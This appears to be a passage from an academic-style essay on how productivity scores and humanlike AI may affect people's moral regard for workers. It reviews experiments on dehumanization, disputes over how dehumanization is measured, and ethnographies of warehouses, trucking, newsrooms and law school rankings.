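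An organizational setting may affect how people treat each other as well as how they see each other. In *How “Organization” Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2015) used five experiments to study whether people feel less obliged to return a favor in such a setting. A weaker sense of obligation could make packers less willing to help each other with jammed machines, even with no ranking on the wall.

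Together, these studies support the idea that having a goal, or simply being at work, leads people to think about others' usefulness. They don't show what a score adds. Supervisors in workplaces without scores also have power, targets and a habit of weighing pros and cons. A ranking could strengthen that habit, or just help them judge more accurately who is useful. Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing participants the same photograph of a packer with her percentile, with a written description of her work, or with neither. They would also need to ask about her pain, since how useful participants find her reveals little about how much they care about her.

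### Contact with humanlike AI

Scoring software may also affect how people morally regard each other if it seems to have a mind. Kim and McGill (2024) argue in *AI-induced dehumanization* that when an AI seems to have feelings, people mentally group it with humans. Because people still think the AI has less of a mind than a person does, they come to see humans as having less of a mind too. Kim and McGill call this assimilation.

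In the first study, 195 people watched a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour, which involved running and jumping over obstacles. Viewers credited the dancing robot with more of a mind. They then read about three things an employer might do to workers and rated their support on seven-point scales.

| Proposal | Average support after dancing robot | Average support after parkour robot |
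|---|---|---|
| Replace meals with shakes | 2.14 | 1.70 |
| House workers in tiny capsule rooms | 3.88 | 3.30 |
| Track every movement with a wristband | 2.97 | 2.58 |
| All three together | 3.04 | 2.64 |

The overall difference is modest (*d* = 0.38), and most people in both groups disliked the proposals. Only the wristband proposal is about monitoring. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the wristband's about one time in nine, though the effect didn't differ reliably between proposals. The two groups felt equally positive about human beings in general, so people may become more willing to accept poor conditions for workers without thinking less of humanity.

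In a later study that used a choice with real consequences, Kim and McGill gave 280 people an article that described AI either as remarkably good at understanding and responding to emotions or as limited. Participants then rated a typical person on a scale from 0 (a mindless object) to 100 (a fully developed human). The average rating was 78 among those who read that AI was good with emotions and 83 among those who read that it was limited.

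Next, participants read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they had a chance of winning. About 65 percent of those who had read about emotionally capable AI chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the others. Kim and McGill interpret this as a sign that the first group cared less about how Amazon treats its workers. That is possible, but an enthusiastic article about AI could also have made a technology company more attractive than a warehouse store. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 28, so the result needs repeating. The choice of gift card is also a very indirect measure of how someone would treat a warehouse worker.

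Two other studies varied the kind of AI more carefully. Participants rated people in general on descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher averages in the next table mean more dehumanization.

| AI that participants saw or read about | Average dehumanization, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Dancing robot with ordinary abilities | 3.32 |
| Parkour robot with ordinary abilities | 2.99 |
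| Dancing robot with X-ray and other superhuman vision | 2.83 |
| Parkour robot with the same superhuman vision | 3.16 |
| Therapy program that responds to emotions | 3.12 |
| Medical program that makes detailed diagnoses | 2.92 |
| Program that summarizes survey answers | 2.86 |

The first four rows come from one study of 451 people and the last three from another of 651. Dancing increased dehumanization when the robot's abilities were comparable to a person's, but reduced it when the robot had superhuman vision. Kim and McGill attribute the reduction to extreme abilities reminding people how different robots are from humans. The reduction counts against the idea that people think less of humanity because machines outperform it. AI has since become more fluent with emotions and more obviously superhuman at some tasks. If Kim and McGill's explanation is right, the first change should increase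 dehumanization and the second should reduce it.

The last three rows are the most relevant to productivity scoring. The therapy program led to more dehumanization than either of the others. The diagnostic program seemed more capable of thought than the survey program, but it did not detectably increase dehumanization. Software that counts scans and computes takt time resembles the diagnostic program much more than the therapy program. These results give little reason to think that ordinary productivity software dehumanizes workers by seeming human. They can't rule out other harms from contact with software, because every group saw some kind of robot or program.

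In a supplementary study, Kim and McGill described the same smart mirror for home workouts in two ways, emphasizing either its accurate measurements of posture or its personal messages of encouragement. Average support for poor treatment of workers was 2.46 after the measurement description and 2.89 after the encouragement description (*d* = 0.40). Participants only read about the mirror, and the workers they judged had nothing to do with it. But if the result carries over to warehouses, an employer who adds an encouraging AI coach to make packing rates feel kinder could leave observers less concerned about the packers than if it had used the rates alone.

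## Whether dehumanization scales measure moral regard

Kim and McGill measured dehumanization with descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Someone who agrees that this describes a packer may simply find her unfriendly. Psychologists disagree about how often ratings on such scales reflect dislike rather than dehumanization, and the answer affects how to interpret any study reporting that a score or a manager makes people "dehumanize" workers.

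### What the scales ask

The psychologist Nick Haslam's dual model distinguishes two ways of denying someone's humanness. In animalistic dehumanization, an observer thinks someone lacks traits that separate people from animals, such as refinement, rationality and self-restraint. In mechanistic dehumanization, the observer thinks the person lacks traits that separate people from machines, such as warmth, depth and emotional responsiveness.

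People tend to believe that animals feel fear but that only humans feel pride or melancholy. According to infrahumanization theory, they attribute less of these uniquely human emotions to outsiders than to members of their own group. Because the measure compares groups, it is better suited to studying how office staff see packers than how packers see the colleague ranked 60th.

On mind-attribution scales, participants rate how capable someone is of thinking, planning and feeling. The "Ascent of Man" scale, which Nour Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015, is much blunter. Participants see a drawing of an ape-like creature turning into an upright human, and move a slider to show how evolved they consider a group. Psychologists call rating a group as less evolved "blatant dehumanization."

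The table adapts a question from each measure to a packer and gives an ordinary reason why someone might answer in the "dehumanizing" direction.

| Measure | Sample question | Another reason for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dual model, animalistic | Does she lack self-restraint, like an animal? | She lost her temper last week |
| Dual model, mechanistic | Is she mechanical and cold, like a robot? | She is shy, or concentrating |
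| Infrahumanization | How much do packers feel pride or melancholy? | The packers he knows keep their feelings private |
| Mind attribution | How capable is she of feeling pain? | She never complains |
| Ascent of Man | Where do packers belong on the drawing? | He dislikes packers, or misread the slider |

### Dislike as an explanation

Most of Haslam's traits are positive, so anyone who thinks badly of a person will tend to deny that she is refined or warm, and this will register as dehumanization on the scale. Over (2020) argues that people credit their own groups with "more positive" traits rather than "more human" ones.

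Florence Enock, Harriet Over and colleagues tested this by adding traits that are unflattering but just as human, such as jealousy and spite. Participants attributed more of the flattering human traits to their own groups and more of the unflattering ones to political opponents, immigrants and criminals. *Dehumanization after all*, a reply that defends trait-based dehumanization, acknowledges that none of the seven experiments found a significant dehumanization effect.

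The psychologist Paul Bloom objects to Kteily and Alexander Landry's proposal that dehumanizing someone means seeing them as less than the ideal human. He argues that, under this definition, attributing any substantial negative trait to someone would count as dehumanizing them. A supervisor who thinks a packer is disorganized would then be dehumanizing her, and the word would mean no more than "thinking badly of".

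### Punishment and parole

The dispute matters most where dehumanization seems to lead to harm. In *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013) reported that the more people dehumanized offenders, the harsher the punishment they wanted for them. Brennan, Enock and Over (2024) ran six preregistered studies to find out why, reported in *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*.

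They began by repeating the original result. One hundred people read five stories about violent crimes, such as a pub customer stabbing another with a broken glass. On scales from 0 to 100, these participants rated each offender on flattering human traits and said how harsh the punishment should be. Each point lower on traits that separate people from animals went with 0.56 points more punishment, and each point lower on traits that separate people from machines went with 0.41 points more. Another hundred people, who read about thieves, showed the same pattern more weakly.

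In the next two studies, with 130 people each, half of the participants rated an offender on flattering human traits and half on unflattering ones, such as "arrogant", "bitter" and "cruel". In the theft study, each extra point on unflattering traits that separate people from animals went with 0.65 points more punishment, while each extra point on flattering ones went with 0.43 points less. If seeing an offender as human protected him, higher ratings on both kinds of trait should have gone with less punishment, since arrogance is a human trait too.

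Humanness could still have a smaller effect of its own. But in the theft study, the unflattering traits had a stronger effect than the flattering ones. If humanness mattered, and good and bad traits otherwise mattered equally, the unflattering traits should have had the weaker effect, because their humanness would partly offset their nastiness.

The last two studies were experiments in which Brennan and colleagues chose how to describe prisoners and asked 136 people per study whether each prisoner should get parole. The table gives average support for parole, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the study that compared human traits with animal ones.

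| Traits in the description | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| Uniquely human | 78.0 ("cultured", "moral") | 27.9 ("corrupt", "bitter") |
| Shared with animals | 77.6 ("energetic", "trusting") | 49.8 ("unrefined", "stupid") |

Humanness made almost no difference when the traits were flattering, but it counted against the prisoner when they were unflattering. This doesn't show that people punish humanness, because "corrupt" and "controlling", both unflattering human traits, suggest that a released prisoner would harm somebody, while "unrefined" doesn't.

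In the other experiment, prisoners with flattering traits averaged 80.6 and those with unflattering traits 38.9. Whether the traits were distinctively human or shared with robots made no detectable difference (58.7 versus 60.8). The flattering robot traits were "helpful", "disciplined", "calm" and "efficient", which are roughly what a high packing rate suggests about a worker. But a parole decision depends mostly on what someone deserves or might do next, so the result is weak evidence about whether a manager would notice that a fast packer's wrist hurts.

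Brennan and colleagues studied only criminals, and they don't claim that dehumanization never happens. But their results show that a low rating on Haslam's flattering traits is weak evidence of dehumanization. Such a rating still reflects part of moral regard, because thinking someone cold or immoral is a judgment of their character.

### Replies from defenders of the concept

Bastian and colleagues considered the objection and reported that how much participants liked an offender didn't explain the link between dehumanization and punishment. But if the liking rating they statistically controlled for doesn't capture everything people hold against an offender, the trait ratings can still reflect some of what it leaves out.

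The Ascent of Man scale seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't name any traits. Kteily and colleagues found that it predicted hostile attitudes even when they controlled for prejudice. But Harriet Over suggests that people who compare a group to animals may be presenting it as low in status and threatening, without believing that its members are less human.

*Why we dehumanize illegal immigrants* reports how Americans explained their ratings of illegal immigrants on the slider. Some thought the immigrants were less than human, some simply disliked them, and some thought they deserved to suffer. Others had misunderstood the scale, made a mistake or rated immigrants and Americans equally. Those who thought immigrants deserved to suffer rated them as more human than did those who disliked them or thought them subhuman, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of people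 who had made mistakes or rated both groups equally. Slider ratings alone would therefore have missed some of the most hostile people in the sample.

The philosopher Phillips argues in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* that people use "human" for a biological species, but also say that a cruel person isn't a "true human", meaning that he lacks a deep commitment to good moral values. On this account, someone can consider his enemies human in the biological sense and subhuman in the normative one. Attributing distinctively human vices to them therefore doesn't prove that he sees them as fully human.

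To answer Bloom, Phillips had to show that "not a true human" means more than "not ideal". In one study, 204 people used scales from 0 to 100 to rate Michael, who is morally perfect, and William, who tries to do right but has sometimes lied and cheated. They rated Michael as the more ideal human (75.7 versus 56.3) but William as the truer one (83.8 versus 64.8). The phrase also doesn't just express dislike, because participants in another study felt slightly warmer toward a perfect character than a flawed one but still rated the flawed one as more truly human.

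Phillips then asked 112 people about twelve groups, including firefighters, telemarketers and serial killers. Participants who saw a group as less truly human had a stronger wish to attack its members, even after Phillips controlled for liking and for how ideal the group seemed. They also had a stronger wish to avoid or exclude its members after the same controls, but true humanness was the weakest of the three predictors of that wish and liking was the strongest. Coworkers are far more likely to avoid a slow packer than to attack her, so the result on avoidance and exclusion matters more for workplaces.

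Phillips's measure captures moral regard directly, but mainly the judgment of character. A low packing rate may do limited damage on this measure, because Phillips found in earlier research that people deny someone is a true human only when they think the person is bad "deep down", not just for behaving badly. A packer who sometimes slacks off resembles William, who behaves badly but isn't thought to be bad deep down.

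### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

None of these replies addresses whether an observer stops caring about someone's pain. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) came closer in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* by defining dehumanization as failing to recognize someone's mind. They measured it by asking how capable people were of planning, feeling pain, loving and hating, so negative emotions counted toward humanity as much as positive ones.

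Their theory distinguishes two motives for harm. People who hurt someone for gain usually don't want the victim to suffer, and they find it easier to go ahead if they think the victim feels little. People who hurt someone as punishment want the victim to suffer and to understand why, which only makes sense if the victim has a mind.

In the first experiment, 187 people gave their views on either buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals, or executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers. People who saw less mind in the sweatshop workers and animals approved more of harming them (a correlation of −0.39, where zero means no relationship). For murderers and soldiers, there was no such relationship (−0.01). The comparison is rough because one of the first two practices involves animals, and rating an animal's mind as limited isn't dehumanization in the usual sense.

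In the second experiment, 101 people answered questions about the same practice, drone strikes, with the dead described as either Iraqi civilians or terrorists. People who saw less mind in the civilians approved of the strikes more (−0.34), but seeing less mind in the terrorists was not linked to more approval (0.11, which could easily be chance).

In the third experiment, 363 people imagined that they could anonymously break a man's thumb. Some would get $2 million for it, while others learned that he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Rai and colleagues described him either just as "a man" or as John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. When money was the motive, average willingness to break his thumb on a seven-point scale was 4.64 for the unnamed man and 3.90 for John. When punishment was the motive, the averages were 4.04 and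 4.13.

This result is relevant to rankings because a rank also leaves out most of what makes someone a particular person. But the description of John gave participants more reason to sympathize with him as well as more evidence that he has a mind, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mind attribution. The evidence that the description mattered more for money than for punishment was also weak, since chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in twelve.

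In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated one central result from each of 26 papers, including this one. Judging by the sample size, the result they chose from this paper was the comparison between John and the unnamed man in the condition where the motive was money. They tested 855 people, compared with 182 in the original, and FORRT's online atlas of replications records the attempt as successful. The replication therefore supports the effect on harm done for money, but apparently didn't retest the contrast with harm done as punishment.

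The last two experiments tested the reverse, whether thinking about harming someone changes how much mind people see in him. Some participants imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin, either for $10 or because he was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. Others read about the same stranger without imagining any harm. The fourth experiment had 352 participants. The fifth, with 362, was the same except that the stranger was asleep, which makes people see less mind in him from the start.

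| Stranger and motive | Mind rating without imagined harm (1 to 5) | Mind rating with imagined harm |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, for money | 4.46 | 3.91 |
| Awake, as punishment | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Asleep, for money | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Asleep, as punishment | 2.98 | 3.60 |

Only the first and last rows show clear differences. People who imagined hurting an awake stranger for money saw less mind in him, while those who imagined punishing a sleeping stranger saw more.

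These findings are compatible with Brennan and colleagues' findings, even though the two papers seem to disagree. Sentencing and parole are largely about what an offender deserves, and Rai's theory also predicts that denying someone's humanity won't make people harsher in those decisions. Brennan's studies leave open whether denying someone's humanity makes people more willing to let that person get hurt when it is profitable or convenient.

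### Useless or lazy

Most harm in a warehouse is a side effect of pursuing something else. Managers don't want packers to have sore wrists, but they profit from high packing rates. Suppose a manager takes a low score to mean that a packer isn't much use. If Rai's results apply here, the manager may care less about her and come to assume that she feels less than she does. He could come to see the packer ranked 8th the same way, because he gains even more by pushing her.

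A coworker who takes the score as a sign of laziness should react differently. He blames her because he believes she could work faster and chose not to. He may refuse to help her or want her to lose her bonus, while still seeing her as fully able to plan and to feel. Blame can be harsh, and it is unfair if her machine kept jamming, but it is compatible with recognition respect as long as he still gives weight to her pain. It also leaves her room to explain, whereas a manager who has stopped caring has no reason to listen.

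The usual scales could easily misdescribe both men. The coworker would probably deny that she is warm or has self-restraint, so he would appear to dehumanize her on Haslam's measure but not on a mind-attribution scale. The manager has nothing against her character and might rate her traits favorably while caring less whether she gets hurt.

Both predictions go well beyond the evidence, because breaking a thumb for $2 million is very different from leaving a coworker to clear her own machine.

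### A test with one score and several causes

An experiment could distinguish indifference from blame by describing the same packer, ranked 60th of 63, and varying the stated cause of her rank. One group would read that she tries hard but has slow hands, a second that she could go faster but takes long breaks, and a third that her machine keeps jamming. A fourth would see the rank with no explanation, to test what cause people assume. A fifth would read about her without seeing a rank. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* describes a related experiment that varied the justification for an immoral act and measured how human the wrongdoer seemed.

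Participants would first decide how much of their bonus to give up so that she could rest an injured wrist. This should come before any questions about her feelings, which might remind them to be kind. They would then rate her character using the "good person" question from Genevsky's experiment. They would also say how much it would matter if her injury got worse, and rate her capacity to plan and to feel pain. Her speed shouldn't affect their pay, so that they have no selfish reason to resent her.

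Participants might refuse to help her because they are indifferent to her or because they blame her. To distinguish the two, participants should also be able to pay a little to cut her bonus and to choose whether she learns why. Someone who blames her should want her to know the reason, while someone who is indifferent shouldn't pay for either option.

| Measure | If they see her as little use | If they see her as lazy |
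|---|---|---|
| Character | About the same as without a rank | Lower |
| Capacity to feel pain | Lower | The same or higher |
| Concern about her injury | Lower | Lower only if they think she deserves it |
| Giving up bonus to help | Less | Less |
| Paying to cut her bonus | Rare | More common |

The group that sees slow hands matters most for testing the first prediction. If people credit the worker with effort, as Celniker's research suggests they will, they may help her more than they would without a rank. That would count against the idea that low usefulness weakens concern. Researchers could repeat the experiment with participants who play her manager and earn a commission on her output, since Rai's theory is about people who stand to gain.

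The study would have to be large. The original effect of describing John instead of "a man" was about 0.33 standard deviations when money was the motive, and effects in Holzmeister's replications averaged 45 percent of the originals. If this effect shrank by the same proportion, to about 0.15 standard deviations, the study would need roughly 700 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Showing that the cause of the score changes the size of the effect would require several times as many.

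## Ethnographies of workplaces run on productivity figures

Participants in the experiments on dehumanization mostly judged strangers, usually for a few minutes. People who use productivity figures at work deal with the same colleagues every week, and over time they might become callous or learn to ignore the numbers. Ethnographers are well placed to notice such changes because they observe and interview the same group for months or years. A few of the people they interviewed in scored workplaces described how their own view of coworkers had changed, though the ethnographers weren't trying to measure moral regard.

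*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) is the study that best matches the packer's workplace. Cheon spent two years researching workers in Amazon's American warehouses. She read three online communities that the workers run, at first for two or three hours a week and later, in two intensive periods, for at least 20 hours a week. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states, for an average of 81 minutes each. Most were in their twenties and none was a manager. Cheon had no access to the warehouse floor, so the study relies on what workers said happened there.

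### How scans become a record

A worker starts her shift by scanning the barcode on her badge, which links her name to everything she does afterward. Items, shelves, containers and workstations have barcodes too. A stower, who loads goods onto shelves, scans each item and then the shelf she puts it on. Her hourly rate and idle time come from these scans.

Workers in the online communities said the standard rate for a new picker was just over 200 items an hour, or one about every 18 seconds, and the peak-season rate was 420, or one every 8.6 seconds. One worker said that a manager would treat even 99.6 percent of the rate as underperformance unless the worker had a good excuse, which for a target of 200 is a shortfall of less than one item an hour.

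According to another worker, the software closely tracks only receiving, stowing, picking and packing. It doesn't register restocking a workstation, clearing away empty containers or training a newcomer. A worker who trained new hires had to enter a code by hand, because the computer would otherwise show someone "doing nothing". Commensuration usually leaves such help out of the comparison, but here it can count against the person who gives it.

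Workers said a manager could come over to ask about a gap of a few minutes. They call these gaps "time off task", a term Amazon uses more narrowly. The worker might explain that her scanner logged her out or that the conveyor stopped, and the manager decides whether to clear the record. One worker said managers sometimes believed his explanations and sometimes gave him a warning for something that wasn't his fault. Another said two hours of recorded idle time would mean instant dismissal.

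The manager therefore judges the worker's character before the record is final, since he has to decide whether the worker is telling the truth. When the system logged one interviewee's hour of work as a break, the manager accepted the worker's explanation. The interviewee attributed this to a good relationship with management and said that others might have trouble. Managers may thus give workers they like cleaner records. If a researcher found that managers think better of workers with good records, part of the reason could be that the managers had already corrected the records of workers they trusted.

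Managers also have their own figures to protect. One worker said managers "hide hours" in the system to make their team's output per hour look better. Cheon and Erickson conclude that workers experience the manager, more than the software, as the unpredictable part of the system. Workers in these warehouses can blame the manager who could have cleared the record and didn't, which complicates the idea that people feel less outrage over bad treatment by software because they have nobody to blame.

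### Workers who helped to supervise

Two of the interviewees had helped managers with the figures, and they described how the work affected them. One had worked with records of who moved which item, where and when. He said the records could show that pickers in a particular aisle were 10 percent slower. He didn't "care who it was", and he called the record "an abstraction of who the person is".

Cheon and Erickson interpret this as desensitization, but it could also be a fair way to read the figures. If everyone who picks from one aisle is slow, the problem is probably the aisle, and a supervisor who ignores the names won't blame a picker for a badly placed shelf. Ignoring the names would be a failure of recognition respect only if the supervisor also stopped caring what working in that aisle did to people, and we can't tell from his remarks whether he did.

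In the other, more troubling account, a woman who had worked as a process assistant, helping to run the picking operation, said that in that job "you have to stop trying to think of everyone as a person". She was busy calculating what rate her pickers could reach and whether she could get through the day. She tried to vary their tasks so that nobody had to pick all day, but when there were many orders, she sometimes forgot, sent someone to pick for ten hours and didn't even say hi. She said she had "fallen into" treating people as numbers, and she worried about doing it again.

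Hardly anyone else in the research on scoring describes their own loss of moral concern. The loss she describes is a lapse of attention. She doesn't say that she came to think pickers felt less pain, or that she thought the slow ones were lazy. If a psychologist had asked her to rate a picker's capacity to feel tired, she would probably have given a normal answer. Questionnaires are bad at detecting this kind of lapse because a question about someone's feelings makes the respondent think about them. Nussbaum expected this kind of lapse in people who see others as tools.

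Individual scores seem to have played little part in it. She was thinking about the total, so she could forget a fast picker as easily as a slow one. A fast picker may even have been the obvious choice to send out for ten hours. A researcher who compared her concern for high and low scorers might have found no difference, even though she was neglecting both.

She had picked items herself and knew how little a rate could mean. To raise her own, she had printed the barcodes for shelves and items and scanned them at her cart so she didn't have to walk to each shelf. She still lost sight of the pickers when she had a target to meet.

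Of the two, only she clearly expresses regret, and two people are too few to show how common the experience is. Other workers said they could sympathize with managers who think in numbers. Amazon surveys workers when they log in, and one question is whether their manager treats them "more like a number than a person". Cheon and Erickson infer from this question that nearly all workers have this experience. That doesn't follow, because an employer may ask about a problem to find out how common it is, and the workers' answers would be much better evidence than the question.

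### Covering for a friend

Scoring also gave workers a new way to help each other. One stower said that when he needed to step away for more than two or three minutes, he asked a friend at a nearby station to stow an item for him, and that they did this for each other. The friend walked over, stowed the item with the stower's scanner and walked back in about 30 seconds, and the system never registered that the stower was gone. The friend gave up a little working time to protect the stower's record, which contrasts with the finding by Granulo and colleagues that algorithmic evaluation makes workers less helpful.

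Other tricks left another worker worse off. The software assigns each picker a route through the warehouse, and a route with widely spaced items lowers the picker's rate. Some pickers who got a bad route logged out for five minutes, until the system gave it to another worker, then logged back in to get a better one. They called this cherry-picking. The stower and his friend could see each other, but a cherry-picker probably never learned who got the bad route. Cheon and Erickson don't report whether cherry-pickers thought about that person.

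Workers had few chances to make friends. They rarely exchanged tips in person because the pace was fast and most workstations were isolated, so they learned about the system mainly online. Granulo's survey suggested that regular social contact protects helpfulness, so a warehouse's layout could affect helpfulness as much as the productivity rate shown on the screen. Cheon and Erickson also found little collective resistance. They suggest this may be because the system measures everyone individually, or because Amazon monitors and obstructs attempts to organize.

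Some workers elsewhere have managed to cooperate more. Craig Gent's study of a food distribution center, which Cheon and Erickson discuss, also describes severe limits on talking, yet a small group there coordinated slowdowns through what Gent calls "collective guile". Kusk and Bossen, whom Cheon and Erickson also cite, found that food couriers depended on their social networks to learn how to choose jobs and working hours, even though they work alone.

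Nearly all the warehouse workers discounted their own figures to some extent. They complained that equipment failed, that awkward items earned no extra credit and that a 15-minute break counted against the hourly rate. Someone who knows this has good reason not to judge a slow colleague harshly. But the interviews mostly cover how workers felt about their own rates, and a worker can excuse her own low rate and still think the packer beside her is lazy.

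### Truckers and their dispatchers

A warehouse manager who doubts a worker's explanation can walk over and look at the machine, but a dispatcher, who tells truckers when and where to drive, may be hundreds of miles away. The sociologist Karen Levy began studying American truckers in 2011, when the government was planning to require electronic logs of driving hours in trucks. In *Truckers 'canaries' in the tech coal mine*, an interview in the trucking magazine Overdrive, Levy describes visiting a couple of dozen truck stops and four companies, and talking to drivers who kept paper logs as well as those with electronic ones.

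The US government's electronic logging rule for truck drivers, which took effect in 2017, was meant to reduce fatigue by enforcing limits on driving hours. But companies often buy the required log as part of a larger management system. Levy explains in *Labor Under Many Eyes* that such a system can also record a driver's speed, fuel use and route, and that some include cameras that check the driver's eyelids for tiredness. Employers see these data, and insurers and companies that sell services such as parking want them too. Some trucking companies have also brought the data into drivers' relationships with coworkers and families, for instance through incentive programs.

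An exchange between a driver and a dispatcher, which a truckers' magazine printed in 2013, illustrates how such data can affect how a person is treated. The dispatcher sent messages as little as a minute apart, pressing the driver to get moving. The driver answered that he was sleeping. The dispatcher kept replying that the driver had hours, meaning he could legally drive for longer. When the driver later reported a bad storm, the dispatcher objected that the Weather Channel showed only an inch or two of rain.

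The log recorded how long the driver could legally drive, but the dispatcher treated it as evidence of how tired he was. The dispatcher was questioning the driver's honesty, which is a character judgment, and dismissing what he said about his own body. The process assistant forgot to ask how her pickers were, whereas the dispatcher heard the driver's answer and didn't accept it. The hours weren't a productivity score, since they didn't measure how well the driver worked, but a packing rate could have the same effect if a manager trusted it over a packer who said her wrist hurt.

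The exchange is an extreme case and doesn't show how dispatchers usually behave. Levy told Overdrive that the magazine reprinted it because it was "pretty wild". She had also talked to companies that used the logs in ways sensitive to drivers, and she thought these tended to be companies that wanted to keep well-qualified people. Some may not collect all the data their systems make available. The interviewer, a company driver named Paul Marhoefer, thought he had received seven raises since electronic logs came in. Companies that use the same device can thus treat drivers very differently, depending partly on how much they need them.

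Many drivers objected to the monitoring because they saw themselves as professionals who made their own decisions. "I'm the captain of my ship", they told Levy. Levy writes that some longtime drivers quit because of the distrust and loss of dignity. They had reason to feel distrusted, but their quitting is evidence of how they thought companies saw them and only indirect evidence of what managers believed.

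Levy also told Overdrive that trucking companies increasingly value data analysis over knowledge of the work. This might explain why a dispatcher would trust a weather map more than a driver who is in the storm. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because the process assistant in the warehouse knew the work well and still lost sight of the people doing it.

More detailed monitoring could make this better or worse. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2022), Levy predicted that truckers would face monitoring of their brainwaves, heart rates and emotions. A fatigue sensor might support a driver who told his dispatcher he was tired, but a normal reading might equally give the dispatcher another reason not to believe him. Much would depend on whether the driver could see the data and use them to refuse a trip.

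### Journalists and their clicks

Journalists have been more successful at keeping numbers from defining their worth. *Making Peace with Metrics* (Christin and Petre, 2020) draws on separate studies of how newsrooms use data about online readers. Angèle Christin did 101 interviews and spent more than 500 hours observing eight newsrooms in New York and Paris. Caitlin Petre did 76 interviews and observed the *New York Times*, the blog publisher Gawker Media and Chartbeat, which sells audience-tracking software to publishers.

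Large screens in many newsrooms showed everyone how many people were reading each article. The *Times* was more cautious and restricted reporters' access to the figures for several years. Page views measure an article's popularity, but managers can easily add them up for each writer. Many publications were introducing bonuses based on traffic when Christin (2014) wrote about the trend for Harvard's Nieman Foundation.

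Most of the journalists and editors called page views a "dumb" metric. Some cared more when prestigious journalists elsewhere shared their articles on Twitter. Editors explained away high or low traffic by saying that readers had bad taste, so it was often the readers who lost esteem. An editor at one magazine took a 10,000-word essay's high traffic as a sign of real interest, but a colleague there didn't think the equally popular advice column deserved the top of the homepage.

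These journalists used their existing standards to interpret the number, whereas in value capture the number would have replaced those standards. They could do this because journalists also measure merit by the opinion of their peers. A packer may be careful or generous, but the warehouse screens show no rival measure of her work. Still, Christin and Petre see much of this talk as a way of making metrics acceptable. Editors showed reporters flattering figures, and managers built in-house software that seemed less threatening than a vendor's, so journalists may have been more influenced by the numbers than they admitted.

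Newsrooms with similar tools also differed in how much the numbers mattered, and to whom. Stanford News (2018) describes Christin's study of newsroom metrics in the United States and France. At a New York website, editors used metrics to make important decisions, but staff writers were fairly unconcerned about them. At a Paris website, the editors were ambivalent and the writers fixated on the figures.

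Staff rebelled when managers tied traffic too openly to money or to individual writers. In December 2012, the top editors of a Paris magazine that Christin and Petre call LaPlace asked their writers to join a "battle for the audience". The editors said they would evaluate writers on traffic and that "the machine" would email each writer a monthly summary. In a joint reply, the writers said they were willing to discuss traffic but asked management not to send "individual emails with quantitative measurements of each journalist's production". Most of the writers later left, and the newsroom shrank from 15 full-time journalists in 2014 to four in 2018.

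At Deadspin, a sports site that had belonged to Gawker Media, new owners wanted four times as many page views and less coverage of topics other than sports. They fired an editor who resisted, and within days the entire editorial staff quit in solidarity. The staff had worked under traffic metrics for years, so being scored hadn't destroyed their loyalty to each other. They were also defending the kind of journalism they wanted to do, so it is hard to know how much of their anger was about the metrics. Journalists may also find it easier to quit than warehouse workers with few other options.

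Gawker had earlier tried a gentler arrangement in which one writer each day had to produce popular posts so that the others could spend time on more substantial stories. A writer's traffic on a given day then depended heavily on whether it was their turn, so colleagues had less reason to treat a low figure as a sign of low ability. A warehouse could do something similar by rotating packers through the stations with awkward boxes before comparing their rates.

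Christin and Petre mainly studied how journalists reconciled metrics with their professional values. Their research provides good evidence that people can discount metrics when judging an article, but much less evidence about what journalists thought of a colleague whose articles nobody read.

### Law schools competing for rank

Nguyen used the rankings of American law schools to illustrate value capture. These rankings grade institutions instead of individuals, and they are visible to the public, including applicants, employers and rival schools. *Rating the Rankings* (2009), which reports on sociological research into law schools, explains that one school can rise only if another falls, so each has an incentive to spend money on improving its numbers whether or not this improves its teaching.

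The effect on individuals is indirect. *US News* counts the test scores and grades of a school's new students, so an admissions officer has a reason to see an applicant as a contribution to the school's median. The officer may admire an applicant who did badly on the test after a difficult childhood and still reject her because the ranking doesn't count what she overcame. If so, the ranking has changed how the officer treats her but not the officer's opinion of her. Interviews about what admissions staff think of applicants would miss this, just as similar interviews might miss the process assistant's neglect.

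Even top schools have found rankings hard to escape. Yale, Harvard and several other law schools stopped sending data to *US News* in 2022, but the magazine kept ranking them using public information. A packer who objects to her rate has even less power, since she can't work without scanning.

### Separating the score from the job

The process assistant blamed the figures for how she treated pickers, but her account contains other explanations. She forgot about the pickers when the volume was high, and she had both authority over them and a target of her own. Someone using a clipboard, with the same authority and the same number of orders to ship, might also have forgotten to say hi. Cheon and Erickson had no warehouse without scores to compare with hers.

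Job insecurity is another possible explanation. Some research suggests that algorithmic control is especially effective on people who aren't used to stable employment and have few alternatives. Workers who are easy to replace may feel like numbers even if nobody measures their output.

The choice of interviewees could have affected the results in either direction. People with grievances may be more likely to join an online community for workers and to talk to a researcher. But many of the people Cheon contacted declined. Some suspected that she worked for Amazon, and others cited confidentiality agreements or said they had no energy to talk, so the most exhausted workers may be missing. The study interviewed no managers, so most of what it reports about how managers see workers is what workers believe. Feeling like a number is a harm in itself, but a worker can feel that way even if her manager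 worries about her.

Despite these limits, the interviews contain details that an experimenter would probably not have thought to measure. The process assistant didn't become cruel, but she dropped her plan for sharing out the hard work when she was busy. A researcher could record how long supervisors leave people on the same task and how often they greet them, on busy and quiet days, with and without individual rates on the screen.

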